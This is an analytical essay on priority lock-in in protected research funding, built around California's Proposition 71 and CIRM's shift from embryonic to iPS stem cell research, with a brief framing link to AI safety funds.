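# Priority lock-in: when protected research funding outlasts its founding priorities, and what AI safety funds can do about it

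## What is priority lock-in, and why would anyone protect research money from politics?

Legislatures approve much public research money in annual budgets. But a government may also raise the money by selling bonds, place it in an endowment, or promise it in a statute or a constitution, so that a later government cannot easily cut or redirect it. Durable funding is research money committed this way for many years.

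Priority lock-in is a risk of protecting research money from politics. The people who set up a fund choose its priorities based on what they know at the time. Lock-in occurs when the field moves on but the fund keeps paying for its founding priorities because its rules forbid change or make it slow or difficult. A fund is not locked in if its managers are free to change priorities but consider the new work and still prefer the old, even if they turn out to be wrong.

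The main example is the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), which the state's voters created in November 2004 by approving Proposition 71. The measure provided $3 billion of borrowed money over ten years for stem cell research and buildings, with priority for work on embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine and Proposition 71*. The Center favoured stem cell research but opposed the measure as a bad precedent. Two years after the vote, researchers in Kyoto reported a way to make cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos.

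### Stem cells and AI safety research

Embryonic stem cells come from the inner cell mass of a blastocyst, an embryo about five days old, and can become any cell type in the body. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) dates the first isolation of human embryonic stem cells to 1998. Harvesting the cells destroys the blastocyst, so some people strongly oppose the work.

Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) are adult cells that researchers have reprogrammed into an embryonic-like state by forcing them to express certain genes. Takahashi and Yamanaka (2006), in *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Mouse Embryonic and Adult Fibroblast Cultures*, did this to mouse cells using four genetic factors, and human iPS cells followed in 2007. Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, date the switch from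 embryonic to iPS cells in clinical studies to 2018 onwards, so it is debatable when California's founding priority went out of date.

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, error or a system pursuing goals that nobody intended. Researchers try to train systems to act as people want (alignment) and to work out what happens inside them (interpretability). They also test and monitor systems for dangerous behaviour.

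### Why researchers want long commitments

Research projects often outlast the budgets that pay for them, and research careers always do. After a bill to fund embryonic stem cell research in Maryland narrowly failed in April 2005, the biologist John Gearhart told Russo (2005), in *Follow the Money*, that any programme the legislature approved later would need a couple of years to get going. Irving Weissman, a Stanford scientist who campaigned for Proposition 71, worried that so much money would end up in poor research. He wanted CIRM to carry it forward until someone could spend it well, perhaps on clinical trials that were still years away, which would be impossible if the money lapsed at the end of each fiscal year.

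People also choose fields partly by whether they expect to find work in them. Alan Trounson, who then ran a research institute in Australia, told Russo that the measure should help give young stem cell investigators confidence in the future of their field. In Stanford Magazine's *What the Stem Cell Initiative Means* (2005), Weissman describes telling scientists he was recruiting abroad that California was the place to go for anyone who wanted to do stem cell research for life.

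Ordinary politics is poor at giving such assurances. Brookings' *Political Myopia and Policy Commitment Devices* (2016) attributes this to short political horizons, which often reach only to the next election. *Durable Policy, Political Accountability, and Active Waste* models repeated elections and finds that even governments accountable to voters invest too little in policies that outlast one electoral cycle.

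### The credibility problem

Short horizons are only part of the problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government that looks far ahead and never changes its aims can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding itself in advance.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will build no dams, but people don't believe it, so they build houses and army engineers then build the dams. Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it.

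In the two-period version of the model, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and private people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a social objective S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). People look ahead, so their early decision depends on the later policy as well: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and then x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). By the second period x₁ is in the past. A government that now does what is best sets π₂ so that

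∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that had settled π₂ at the start would have counted its effect on x₁ too:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The additional term is what the government gains from being believed. It disappears only if the later policy doesn't affect early decisions, or if those decisions don't affect S.

A young scientist's decision to enter a field depends on the support she expects to find there ten years later. Once she has trained and her university has built the laboratory, the government can pay less than it promised, because she cannot easily start again. If she expects this, she chooses another field. A binding commitment solves the problem, and a fund that later governments cannot raid is one way to make it.

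A binding rule can be flexible. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") or set out in advance how policy will respond as circumstances change. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports either kind of rule.

### Why founders bind their successors

Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the objective. In politics, the next government may have different goals, and the reasons for binding it are more self-interested.

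In a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle describe two dangers facing a coalition that passes a law. Administrators may depart from what the coalition intended, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift, or a later coalition may rewrite the law, which they call coalitional or legislative drift. Guarding against one tends to expose the founding coalition to the other, because protecting an agency from later politicians also prevents them from correcting it.

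Founders care about a later rewrite because the prospect of one affects the support they can get now. Legislators collect votes and backing at once, while a law benefits its supporters over many years, so supporters who expect the next legislature to undo the law will offer less for it (Johnson, *Murray Horn Revisited*). Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, argues that legislators therefore make the deal last by protecting the agency from their successors. There is some evidence that politicians behave this way. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of the theory, reports Craig Volden's finding that US state legislators use insulated boards more when their political future is less certain.

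Protecting an agency from politics may not work, because the election that brings in a hostile majority also gives that majority the votes to repeal the protection, as Lewis (2004) points out in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. Close to 60 per cent of the US federal agencies created since 1946 had gone by the time he wrote. Yet among agencies created between 1946 and 1997, he found that those Congress had insulated from the president lasted longer. He thinks this is because they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish them. He adds that shielding an agency from both president and Congress keeps its policy close to the wishes of the Congress that created it. The founders would count that as success, but for a research fund in a changing field it is lock-in. Lewis measured how long agencies survive, however,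 which is weaker evidence about what they go on doing.

Shepsle himself later argued, in *The political economy of state reform* (1999), that trying to wall policy off from elected politicians undermines the legitimacy that representative government needs, and that designers should channel political ambition instead of excluding it. This objection weighs more heavily on a coalition that expects to lose power and ties its opponents' hands than on people who bind themselves. An old defence of constitutions, which Brookings repeats, describes them as limits imposed "by Peter when sober on Peter when drunk", and that defence doesn't cover binding someone else.

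### Amount, lifespan and purpose

A fund can separately protect its amount, its lifespan and its purpose (what the money may or must pay for). For example, a legislature could guarantee $300 million a year for ten years for medical research in general and let a committee choose the subjects each year. That would give a scientist deciding whether to enter medical research most of the assurance that the credibility argument calls for.

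Lock-in comes mainly from protecting a fund's purpose. A long lifespan makes it worse, since a narrow purpose that expires after two years does little harm. But a large, long-lived fund can follow its field as it changes if its purpose is broad. The usual legal tools protect the money, the lifespan and the purpose together, because a bond measure or constitutional clause is a single text amended by one procedure. Under Proposition 71, legislators needed 70 per cent of both houses to change either the purpose or the funding.

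Protecting a specific field was more than legally convenient, because many of the measure's backers cared about this particular research. Since August 2001, federal policy had limited funding for it to embryonic cell lines that already existed. Some backers had children with conditions that the research might one day treat, and a guarantee of money for science in general would have offered them much less. Researchers with narrow skills also want money guaranteed for their own field, because a promise to fund medicine does little for someone who has spent ten years learning to grow embryonic cells.

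The wish to control the agency also encourages founders to define a fund's purpose tightly. Gersen describes a substitution effect in which politicians who cannot easily correct an agency after the fact prefer to restrict it beforehand. Founders who shield a fund from later legislatures give up much of that later correction, so a tightly written purpose becomes more attractive to them just as they make it hard to change.

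The same theory also gives a reason against doing so. Restrictions written in advance cannot reflect what an agency's experts learn later, and Gersen reports that politicians generally do better to give an agency more discretion when they are less sure than its experts how a policy will turn out. Few policies have less predictable results than research funding. Founders therefore have reason to protect a fund's amount and lifespan if they are unsure of the next election, but to leave its purpose open if they are unsure of the science. An open purpose increases the risk of capture, in which grantees, patient groups or politicians who gain from a fund's choices come to control them.

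### Four layers in which priorities set

A fund's legal text can lock in a priority, as Proposition 71 did with its preference for embryonic stem cell research. This is the easiest kind of lock-in to see and, with enough votes, to change.

The next layer is the governing board, which at CIRM had 29 members. Elected officials and university chancellors chose 27 of them from groups specified in the measure: universities and research centres, biotechnology companies, and advocates for particular diseases. A seat reserved for an advocate for one disease stays reserved whatever researchers discover. The first appointee was Philip Pizzo, dean of Stanford's medical school, whose researchers were likely to apply for the money.

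Buildings and staff last longer than most boards. CIRM paid for research facilities as well as grants, and a laboratory fitted out for one kind of work, with people trained in it, makes that work cheaper to continue. Researchers' habits in choosing materials can be just as hard to change. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* counts 185 embryonic stem cell studies that CIRM helped to fund, published between 2008 and 2011. California had created CIRM partly so that scientists could use cell lines the federal government would not support, but 171 of the studies (92.4 per cent) used the early lines that NIH had approved. Many of the teams also held NIH grants, which might explain the choice, but 63 of the 75 studies without NIH money still used at least one of the old lines. Habit worked against the founders' wishes here, which suggests that rewriting a fund's purpose will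 not by itself change how researchers use the money.

A fund creates a group of people who depend on it. Within weeks of the vote, Weissman complained to *Stanford Magazine* that he had never met so many people, even at his own university, who now called themselves stem cell biologists. He thought they were opportunists. Whatever their motives, researchers who have renamed their work to suit a fund have a reason to resist any change in what it pays for, and so do the patient groups and companies that campaigned for it.

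### The argument in steps

Critics can turn all this into an argument against protecting research money:

1. The founders of a durable fund choose its purpose by what they know in the founding year.
2. During the fund's protected life the field moves, and other subjects or methods come to deserve the money more.
3. The legal tools that protect the fund's amount and lifespan also protect its purpose, so that changing the purpose is impossible, slow or costly.
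4. Where the text does leave room for change, the board, the staff and the grantees keep the fund on its old course.
5. Money without such protection would have followed the field sooner.
6. What the fund loses by lagging behind is greater than what it gains from steady support.

Conclusion: in a fast-moving field, governments should not protect research money from ordinary politics.

Someone could accept the first four premises, which describe lock-in, and still reject the conclusion. A locked fund may be slow, but it may still be better than no fund, since the alternative is a yearly budget with its own delays and fashions. A drafter can do most about the premise on legal tools, because nothing in the credibility argument requires a fund to fix its methods along with its money. But a well-drafted purpose clause would not be enough to defeat the argument. If the people around a fund keep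 it to its first priorities whatever the text permits, the lag remains and is harder to see without a legal cause.

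## What did California's Proposition 71 fix, and how could it be changed?

In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, formally the *California Stem Cell Research and Cures Act*. It added an article to the state constitution, a set of bond provisions, and a chapter of ordinary law on how CIRM would spend the money, each with its own procedure for change. The rule that people came to read as a preference for embryonic cells was in the ordinary law, which the legislature could amend.

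### The money

Voters authorised $3 billion of general obligation bonds, which the state must repay out of its general revenue. The state could issue up to $350 million of them a year from 2005 and carry any unissued amount into later years. CIRM would therefore lose no funding by starting slowly, which was the assurance Weissman had wanted. A committee of six decided when to sell the bonds. CIRM held half the votes, through its chairman and two other board members whom the chairman picked, and the state treasurer, controller and director of finance held the rest.

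Under the constitutional article, CIRM receives its money without regard to fiscal year, and neither the legislature nor the governor may transfer it to another purpose. The ordinary law required at least 97 per cent of the bond proceeds, after financing costs, to go to grants and their oversight, and at least 90 per cent of the grant money to go to research. It also capped the share of research money that CIRM could commit in each of its first ten years, and the cap rose from 5.6 per cent in the first year to 11.3 per cent in the fourth. None of these rules reserved a share for a particular disease or type of cell.

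The constitutional text protected CIRM from legislators, but lawsuits still held up its bonds for almost three years. In the meantime, CIRM operated partly on $45 million from private buyers of its notes, who knew they would lose the money if the state lost in court. Robert Klein, the chairman, thanked them at CIRM's board meeting of 3 October 2007. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, who supported the agency, lent another $150 million, according to *SB1565* (2008), a post on the blog California Stem Cell Report.

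### The board and the reviewers

Five of the board's 29 members came from University of California campuses with medical schools. The governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller each chose three more, one from a university, one from a non-profit research institute and one from a life science company. Ten seats belonged to advocates for named conditions. Nine of these seats covered one condition each (spinal cord injury, Alzheimer's disease, type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, heart disease, cancer, Parkinson's disease, mental illness and HIV/AIDS), and the tenth covered both multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. These members elected a chairman and vice-chairman. Campus appointees and advocates could serve two eight-year terms, so someone who joined at the start could stay until 2020.

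The drafters took some precautions against capture. Company members could not come from firms developing therapies with pluripotent or progenitor cells, and no member could take part in decisions on grants to their own employer. But members could vote on grants to other non-profit institutions in the same field, and advocates could vote on research into the diseases they represented.

Applications went first to a Grants Working Group of 23 people: 15 scientists with national reputations in stem cell research, seven of the board's disease advocates, and the chairman. Only the scientists scored applications for merit. The whole group then voted on what to recommend, and the board made the final decision.

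This structure tied CIRM far more tightly to stem cells in general than to embryonic ones. Every scientific reviewer had to come from stem cell research, and the chairman had to have a record of successful advocacy for it, but no seat required a connection to embryonic research. If the best treatment for diabetes turned out to be a drug, the people deciding whether CIRM should fund it would be specialists in another field.

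### The priority rule and its exception

Section 125290.60(c)(1)(C) of the Health and Safety Code requires a "high priority" for pluripotent and progenitor cell research that "cannot, or is unlikely to, receive timely or sufficient ...". The next sentence bars CIRM from paying for "other research categories" that NIH funds. The stated aim was to keep California from duplicating or replacing federal money.

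The word "embryonic" does not appear in the measure. Its drafters defined pluripotent cells as cells that can renew themselves and have broad potential to become multiple adult cell types, and progenitor cells as partly specialised cells that can still divide and produce specialised ones. To qualify for priority, a project had to involve one of these cell types and face a shortage of federal money. Human embryonic stem cells were the obvious case in 2004 because of the federal funding limits of August 2001, so campaigners could present the measure as a vote for embryonic research even though the law did not single it out.

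Tying the priority to a gap in federal funding made it more flexible than naming a method would have. If the federal government had lifted its limits and funded embryonic work generously, that work would have lost its priority at CIRM. But the same rule could pull CIRM away from the rest of the field, because a new method lost its priority in California once it had proved itself and NIH began to fund it well. That would have suited founders who wanted to fill a gap, but it is a poor rule for a fund that is supposed to follow the best science.

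Under the exception in subparagraph (D), CIRM may fund other medical research, or any stem cell proposal not funded under the priority, if at least two-thirds of a quorum of the working group recommend it as a "vital research opportunity". The measure defines this elsewhere as a "substantially superior research opportunity vital to advance medical science". Human reproductive cloning is never eligible.

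A vital research opportunity needs only two to four more votes than an ordinary recommendation. A quorum is 65 per cent of the members eligible to vote, or 15 if all 23 are eligible. With 15 present, an ordinary recommendation takes eight votes and a vital research opportunity takes ten. With all 23 present, they take 12 and 16. The larger obstacle may be that the board cannot invoke the exception itself, because the recommendation has to come from the reviewers.

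### An iPS application in 2008

Suppose that in early 2008 a geneticist at a California university wanted CIRM to pay for turning skin cells from patients with an inherited disease into iPS cells. The constitutional article would have allowed this, since it lets CIRM fund all kinds of stem cell research.

The definition of pluripotent cells was less clear. iPS cells fit its opening sentence because they can renew themselves and become many cell types. But the drafters added that pluripotent cells "may be derived" from embryos left over from fertility treatment, or from somatic cell nuclear transfer, which moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. They did not mention reprogramming, which nobody had yet reported. A strict lawyer could treat the two sources as a complete list, though the word "may" suggests that they are examples.

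The federal funding test was harder for her to meet. Her cells had never been part of an embryo, so the 2001 limits did not apply and NIH was free to fund her. She would have had to argue that federal support was unlikely to be timely or sufficient. That was plausible when the method had been used in human cells for only a few months, but it would become less plausible every year. A colleague who wanted to compare iPS cells with newly made embryonic lines would have passed easily, because federal grants could not pay for work on the new lines.

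If reviewers had decided that NIH already covered her category of work, the prohibition would have applied and she would have needed the two-thirds vote. Her career could also have counted against her, because reviewers scored applicants partly on their record in pluripotent and progenitor cell biology, which a geneticist new to the field would lack. They could set that criterion aside only for a vital research opportunity, so the exceptional route had one advantage for an outsider.

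In practice, CIRM removed most of these obstacles through the wording of its *New Cell Lines* call. The call, with applications due in February 2008, offered up to $25 million for new embryonic lines and for pluripotent lines from other sources, and it named iPS cells as an example of the second category. CIRM planned up to eight awards in each. Applicants had to explain, "if applicable", why the federal government was unlikely to fund their project, and projects that federal programmes could not fund would get "particular consideration". The call describes the review process in some detail without mentioning a vital research vote, so CIRM seems to have treated iPS cells as pluripotent cells within its priority. The board approved 18 awards on 27 June 2008, several of them for iPS cells.

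### How CIRM's leaders reasoned

The idea for that call predates human iPS cells. At the October 2007 board meeting, Arlene Chiu, a senior member of CIRM's science staff, reported that Yamanaka and others had reprogrammed adult cells only in mice, and that "the time is ripe to see if we can do the same" in humans. Board members asked whether companies could apply, who would own the cell lines, and whether the lines could be used to model disease. Nobody asked whether reprogrammed cells fit the priority clause, and the vote was unanimous.

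In March 2007, Klein explained that CIRM was concentrating on embryonic cells at first because of the federal restrictions, and promised that later grants would support a diverse range of stem cell projects, according to California Healthline's *California Takes Lead in Stem Cell Research Funding*. When researchers announced human iPS cells that November, he said "it would be insane to really desert the gold standard" while nobody knew how the new cells would behave in three or five years. California Healthline's *Stem Cell Discovery Will Affect Research at California Agency*, which reported his remarks, adds that Yamanaka himself accepted that embryonic cells remained the method of choice, and that CIRM had already given a few grants for reprogramming.

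At the March 2008 board meeting, CIRM's president, Alan Trounson, argued that scientists needed more embryonic stem cell lines than federal rules allowed (transcript, CIRM 2008). He described a Harvard comparison of 17 lines, which differed in how readily they became particular tissues even under identical treatment. One was best for pancreatic cells and another for heart muscle. He also drew the board's attention to a review of treatments using adult blood and marrow cells, telling members that "we are actually across the whole space".

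The speakers gave reasons about science and funding gaps, and none complained that the law forced them to prefer embryonic cells. A later call, CIRM's *Tools and Technologies I*, was also open to adult stem cells, and it again gave particular consideration to work that was unlikely to win federal money. Administrators who read the priority as a preference in close decisions had wide discretion over what to fund.

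### The rules for changing the rules

Section 8 of the measure let legislators amend its statutory provisions, except those on bonds, from 2007, the third full calendar year after adoption. A bill needed the votes of 70 per cent of the membership of each house and the governor's signature, and its final text had to be public for 14 days before each vote. Any amendment also had to "enhance the ability of the institute" to pursue the aims of its grants and loans.

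| Part of Proposition 71 | What it fixed | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Article XXXV of the constitution | CIRM's existence and broad purposes; the ban on diverting its money | Voters |
| Bond provisions | The $3 billion total and the $350 million yearly ceiling | Voters |
| Other statutory provisions | Board seats, the priority rule, the vital research exception | Voters, or 70 per cent of each house with the governor's signature |
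| CIRM's own plans and calls for applications | Which projects CIRM invited in a given year | CIRM's board, by a majority of a quorum |

Repealing the constitutional article required a public vote, so Senator John Moorlach proposed one in the California Senate's *Senate Constitutional Amendment No. 7* (2017).

Amending Proposition 71 required a 70 per cent vote in each house of the legislature. No other kind of bill needed so many votes, California Stem Cell Report (2008) pointed out, and even the two-thirds required for the state budget had just left California deadlocked for two months. But the 70 per cent rule added only two votes to a two-thirds majority in the 80-member Assembly, raising it from 54 to 56, and one vote in the 40-member Senate, from 27 to 28. The requirement that an amendment further the programme's purposes could be a greater obstacle, since opponents could argue that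 what was being changed was itself the purpose.

### The bill of 2008

Senators Sheila Kuehl, a Democrat, and George Runner, a Republican, tested the procedure in its second year of use. Their *Senate Bill No. 1565* (California Senate, 2008) originally aimed to give uninsured Californians access to drugs that CIRM had helped to fund, and to limit what public programmes paid for those drugs. It also asked the Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews government efficiency, to study how CIRM was run. In early June the sponsors added a section that lowered the vote required for a vital research opportunity from two-thirds of a quorum to a simple majority.

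SB 1565 was meant to let CIRM fund the most promising research whether or not it used embryonic cells, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1565 Senate Bill* (2008), a staff analysis for legislators. According to the same analysis, CIRM replied that the two-thirds threshold had not yet stopped it from funding any proposal. This evidence is useful, but it comes from an interested party and doesn't account for researchers who never applied because they expected to fail.

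CIRM's board voted unanimously against the bill on 27 June 2008, the day it approved the first grants under the New Cell Lines call. On 10 July, Klein, Trounson and the vice-chairman, Ed Penhoet, wrote to Kuehl (CIRM, *SB 1565*, 2008), offering to recommend a neutral position if she dropped the voting change and gave them more flexibility on drug prices. They wrote that the voting change would eliminate "the priority that Proposition 71 places on human embryonic stem cell research", and that the proposition allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. They also worried that an amendment would "send the wrong message" when opponents of embryonic research were using recent discoveries to argue that it was no longer needed.

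They had a point about the votes, because the working group already needed a majority to recommend anything, so a simple majority for vital research opportunities would have added no hurdle. The words "high priority" would have stayed in the law with little effect. Their account of the text is weaker. Voters enacted a priority for pluripotent and progenitor cells that lacked federal money, and CIRM was using that wider meaning in its own calls for applications while telling legislators that the priority was for embryonic cells.

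The same three officials made the lock-in argument themselves when they objected to putting a drug-pricing formula into law. They argued that "we cannot anticipate all of the challenges we will face in the future" and that the 70 per cent rule might prevent a later legislature from correcting a mistake. Both objections apply equally to a research priority written in 2004.

By August the two sides were close to agreement on prices, but in a further letter CIRM (2008) still rejected the voting change. In an article published by the taxpayer group Consumer Watchdog, Sue North, who handled the agency's relations with the legislature, called the change "the line in the sand". Industry and some patient advocates also opposed the bill. One advocate, in Stem Cell Battles' *On the Defeat of Senate Bill 1565*, called it perhaps the fifth legislative attack on the programme, but conceded that Kuehl's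 main purpose was noble. People who had spent four years fighting off lawsuits and hostile bills were unlikely to see a change in the voting rule as routine.

The Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 7, more than the 56 it needed, and the Senate sent it to the governor. Schwarzenegger vetoed it in late September. He wrote that it would undermine "the express intent of Proposition 71" by removing the priority for embryonic research, as SF Business Times' *California Governor Schwarzenegger Vetoes Stem Cell Bill* reported. He added that CIRM was already achieving the measure's goals, according to California Healthline's *Bill To Rework Parts of California Stem Cell Agency Vetoed*.

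An ordinary veto, after hard lobbying by CIRM, preserved the founding priority, even though the bill had cleared the supermajority requirement with eight votes to spare in the Assembly. The special procedure mattered less directly, by giving CIRM and the governor a legal argument that the legislature could not override the founders' intent. Legislators cleared the threshold again in 2010 with Senate Bill 1064, which lifted the measure's cap of 50 CIRM employees and required regular performance audits, and this time Schwarzenegger signed the bill.

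### An early charge of lock-in

Five weeks after the veto, K. Lloyd Billingsley wrote in a column for the Eureka Reporter (2008) that more than 800 laboratories had taken up the iPS technique, but that CIRM was not among them because it was "locked into the embryonic method". He thought the Kuehl–Runner bill would have brought some much-needed diversity by allowing CIRM to fund other kinds of stem cell research.

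This was wrong. The law already allowed such funding, and CIRM had approved iPS grants in June. But Billingsley's mistake is understandable, because he believed what the agency's own leaders had been telling legislators for months, that the measure existed to give embryonic research priority. The governor had just vetoed a bill on that ground.

A narrower criticism would have been harder to answer. Proposition 71 made it more difficult for CIRM to fund good work that NIH also supported, and it let reviewers from one field decide on exceptions. When legislators tried to loosen this rule, CIRM fought to keep it, even though CIRM said the rule had never affected a grant.

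## Did the mandate keep CIRM in embryonic stem cells after iPS cells arrived?

CIRM's grants are mostly evidence against lock-in. In 2007 the agency funded only research on embryonic cells or cloning. In June 2008, seven months after the announcement of human iPS cells, half the awards in one round went to projects that used only iPS cells. In October 2009 most projects in its largest research round to that point used neither embryonic nor iPS cells, and in March 2013 it devoted a whole round to iPS cells.

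### The grants, round by round

The most detailed count of CIRM's research grants is the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *The Ethical Stems of Good Science*, which covers 2007 to 2012. The institute opposes abortion and embryonic stem cell research, and its analyst, Gene Tarne, used the counts to argue that CIRM's own choices had made embryonic work hard to justify. His totals for the two rounds that matter most here, June 2008 and October 2009, match CIRM's announcements and grant list.

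The table uses Tarne's figures, except for the October 2009 split, which is a recount from CIRM's project descriptions. The last row comes from his later Charlotte Lozier Institute article, *New California Grants Once Again Bolster Ethical Stem Cell Alternatives*. A project counts as embryonic if it used any embryonic cells, even alongside iPS cells.

| Round | Awards | Embryonic cells or cloning | Other stem cells only | Neither | Money for embryonic projects |
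|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED and Comprehensive, early 2007 | 101 | 101 | 0 | 0 | all $121m |
| New Cell Lines, June 2008 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 | $11m of $23m |
| Tools and Technologies I, December 2008 | 23 | 16 | 2 | 5 | $14m of $19m |
| Early Translational I, April 2009 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | $35m of $68m |
| Disease Teams I, October 2009 | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 | $72m of $230m |
| Early Translational II, October 2010 | 19 | 5 | 12 | 2 | $18m of $67m |
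| Early Translational III, May 2012 | 21 | 6 | 15 | 0 | $19m of $69m |
| iPS cell bank and related awards, March 2013 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | none of $32m |

Tarne left out buildings, training and several mixed rounds, which distorts the picture in both directions. In 2008 CIRM gave $59 million to early-career scientists. According to its grant list, some of them worked on adult liver regeneration, tooth-forming stem cells or iPS cells, so the portfolio that year was more mixed than the table suggests.

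CIRM did move away from embryonic cells, but less sharply than Tarne's account implies. In 2010 it spent $25 million on preventing the immune system from rejecting transplanted cells. This is mainly a problem for embryonic cells, because a patient's own cells should not provoke rejection. Tarne mentions this round only in a footnote, but adding it to the translational round of October 2010 raises the embryonic share of the money from 27 to 47 per cent. In 2011 CIRM also approved a $25 million loan to the company Geron for a trial of embryonic cells in spinal cord injury. Geron soon abandoned the trial, citing its finances, and repaid the $6.4 million it had received.

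### 2007 and 2008

CIRM's managers chose to fund only embryonic work in 2007. Money had become available before they finished their strategic plan, and CIRM's *SEED Grant* call directed it to "the greatest immediate need", which they took to be human embryonic stem cells. Nobody had yet made human iPS cells when the board approved the grants in February and March 2007, so even a fund with no priorities could not have funded work on them, though it could have funded research on adult stem cells, which received almost nothing.

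CIRM had fixed the even split of June 2008 in advance, so it doesn't show that CIRM judged both kinds of cell to deserve equal support. CIRM's *RFA Concept Proposal*, which went to the board before anyone had reported human iPS cells, reserved eight of the 16 awards for "novel, alternate methods", a category broad enough to include whichever method succeeded first.

Applicants went further than the quota required. By Tarne's count, five of the eight embryonic projects also planned to use iPS cells, so 13 of the 16 projects involved them. The titles on CIRM's list support his count of eight projects on iPS cells alone. The list now has 18 entries because the board added one more award that December, according to CIRM (2008), and one project appears under two institutions. When it announced the June awards, CIRM still called embryonic cells the "gold standard" (CIRM's *$24 Million in New Stem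 Cell Research Funding Awarded* (2008)).

In one of the eight iPS projects, Fred Gage's laboratory at the Salk Institute made iPS cells from four people with a history of schizophrenia and five without, and grew them into neurons. The patients' neurons formed fewer connections, and the antipsychotic drug loxapine reversed the deficit. *CIRM tools and technologies* (Collins and Shepard, 2020) describes this and a dozen other projects, most of them disease models built from iPS cells. Collins and Shepard work for CIRM and chose successful examples, so their review shows what the agency could fund under its mandate but is weak evidence of how the average grant turned out.

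### The disease teams of October 2009

CIRM's disease team awards gave each team four years to prepare an application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start a clinical trial. Two California Healthline articles differ on which cells the first 14 teams used. *California's Stem Cell Agency Awards $230M for 14 Research Grants* reported that four used embryonic stem cells and that iPS cells were among those used by the rest. *New Grants Aim To Help California Scientists Leverage Stem Cells* reported that four used embryonic or iPS cells.

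The project titles do not settle the matter, since only one mentions embryonic cells and one mentions iPS cells. CIRM's *Novel funding mechanism speeds the path of research* (2009) describes each project, and from those descriptions the awards divide as follows:

- Four projects, with $71.5 million, planned treatments made from embryonic cells for type 1 diabetes, macular degeneration, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and stroke.
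- One project, with $11.7 million, planned to treat a severe inherited skin disease with genetically modified iPS cells.
- Six projects, with $86.5 million, used other stem cells. Three modified patients' blood-forming cells to treat HIV or sickle cell disease, two used neural stem cells to carry drugs into brain tumours, and one used cells from the patient's own heart.
- Three projects, with $60 million, would transplant no cells. They aimed to develop drugs or antibodies that kill cancer stem cells, the cells thought to give rise to tumours.

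Nine of the 14 projects, with 64 per cent of the money, used neither embryonic nor iPS cells. CIRM had moved away from its founding priority, but in this round mostly to older methods. iPS cells received about 5 per cent of the money.

The embryonic share later fell further. CIRM's *Disease Team Research I* page now lists a total of $182.8 million for the round and no funding for the diabetes project, so the other three embryonic projects account for 23 per cent of the total. When CIRM chose eight more disease teams in July 2012, only one project's title mentioned embryonic cells.

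Andrew Pollack of the New York Times called the 2009 awards "a departure from the program's original mission", in an article quoted by California Stem Cell Report. A year earlier, Lloyd Billingsley had accused the agency of being unable to leave that mission.

### The iPS cell bank

In March 2013 CIRM put $32 million into collecting and storing iPS cells. About $16 million was for making 9,000 cell lines and $10 million for a bank to store and distribute them. Seven other projects collected tissue from patients with particular diseases. Tarne pointed out that CIRM had never paid for a similar bank of embryonic cells. *Human iPSC banking*, a 2019 review, counts 1,556 lines in the collection, covering 23 types of disease, well short of the 9,000 planned.

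CIRM had also broadened its funding by then. In 2014 it gave $40 million to a centre for stem cell genomics, according to the centre's website (CESCG). By March 2014, more than $600 million of the $1.8 billion it had awarded was for turning research into treatments (CIRM's *Development Portfolio Update*).

### The embryonic lines that researchers used

In its first years, CIRM's money did little to widen the range of embryonic stem cell lines that researchers used. Nearly all of the 185 CIRM-funded papers counted in *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* used the early lines that NIH had approved, and 143 (77.3 per cent) used no others.

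The researchers argue that scientists anywhere would have made similar choices, because the first lines to appear had a lasting advantage. They tested the idea with a simple model in which each new paper uses two cell lines. Each choice has a probability p of being a completely new line, and they set p at 0.15 to match the data. Otherwise the choice falls on an existing line i, with a probability that depends on kᵢ, the number of earlier papers that used it:

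P(line i) = (1 − p) · kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

In one model of how scientists choose embryonic stem cell lines, if 100 papers have used one line and five have used another, the next paper is 20 times as likely to use the first. Over 1,000 runs, the model produced a pattern close to the real one in 2,338 papers from around the world, 996 of which used a single line called H9. The model doesn't include government policy. Countries with strict laws also used much the same lines as countries with permissive ones, and German scientists largely kept to the old lines after their law loosened in 2008.

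Such habits make sense because a laboratory may already have an old line in its freezer and can compare its results with years of published data. The researchers accept that other models might fit equally well. Their study also stops at 2011, too early to test the lines that CIRM paid scientists to create, because the first money for those projects was due in August 2008 and the grants ran for up to three years.

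A census that CIRM staff compiled from grantees' progress reports (CIRM (2012)) shows somewhat more variety. Across 97 awards, scientists used 138 different embryonic lines, and three of the ten most popular lacked NIH approval. But grantees relied heavily on two early lines, with 77 of the awards using H9 and 53 using H1.

Moving to iPS cells does not necessarily end this pattern. The same researchers found 201 iPS papers published up to 2011 that used existing lines. More than half used lines from the three laboratories that had produced the first human iPS lines in 2007. The pattern was weaker than with embryonic cells because many groups could make their own iPS lines.

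### What the Institute of Medicine found

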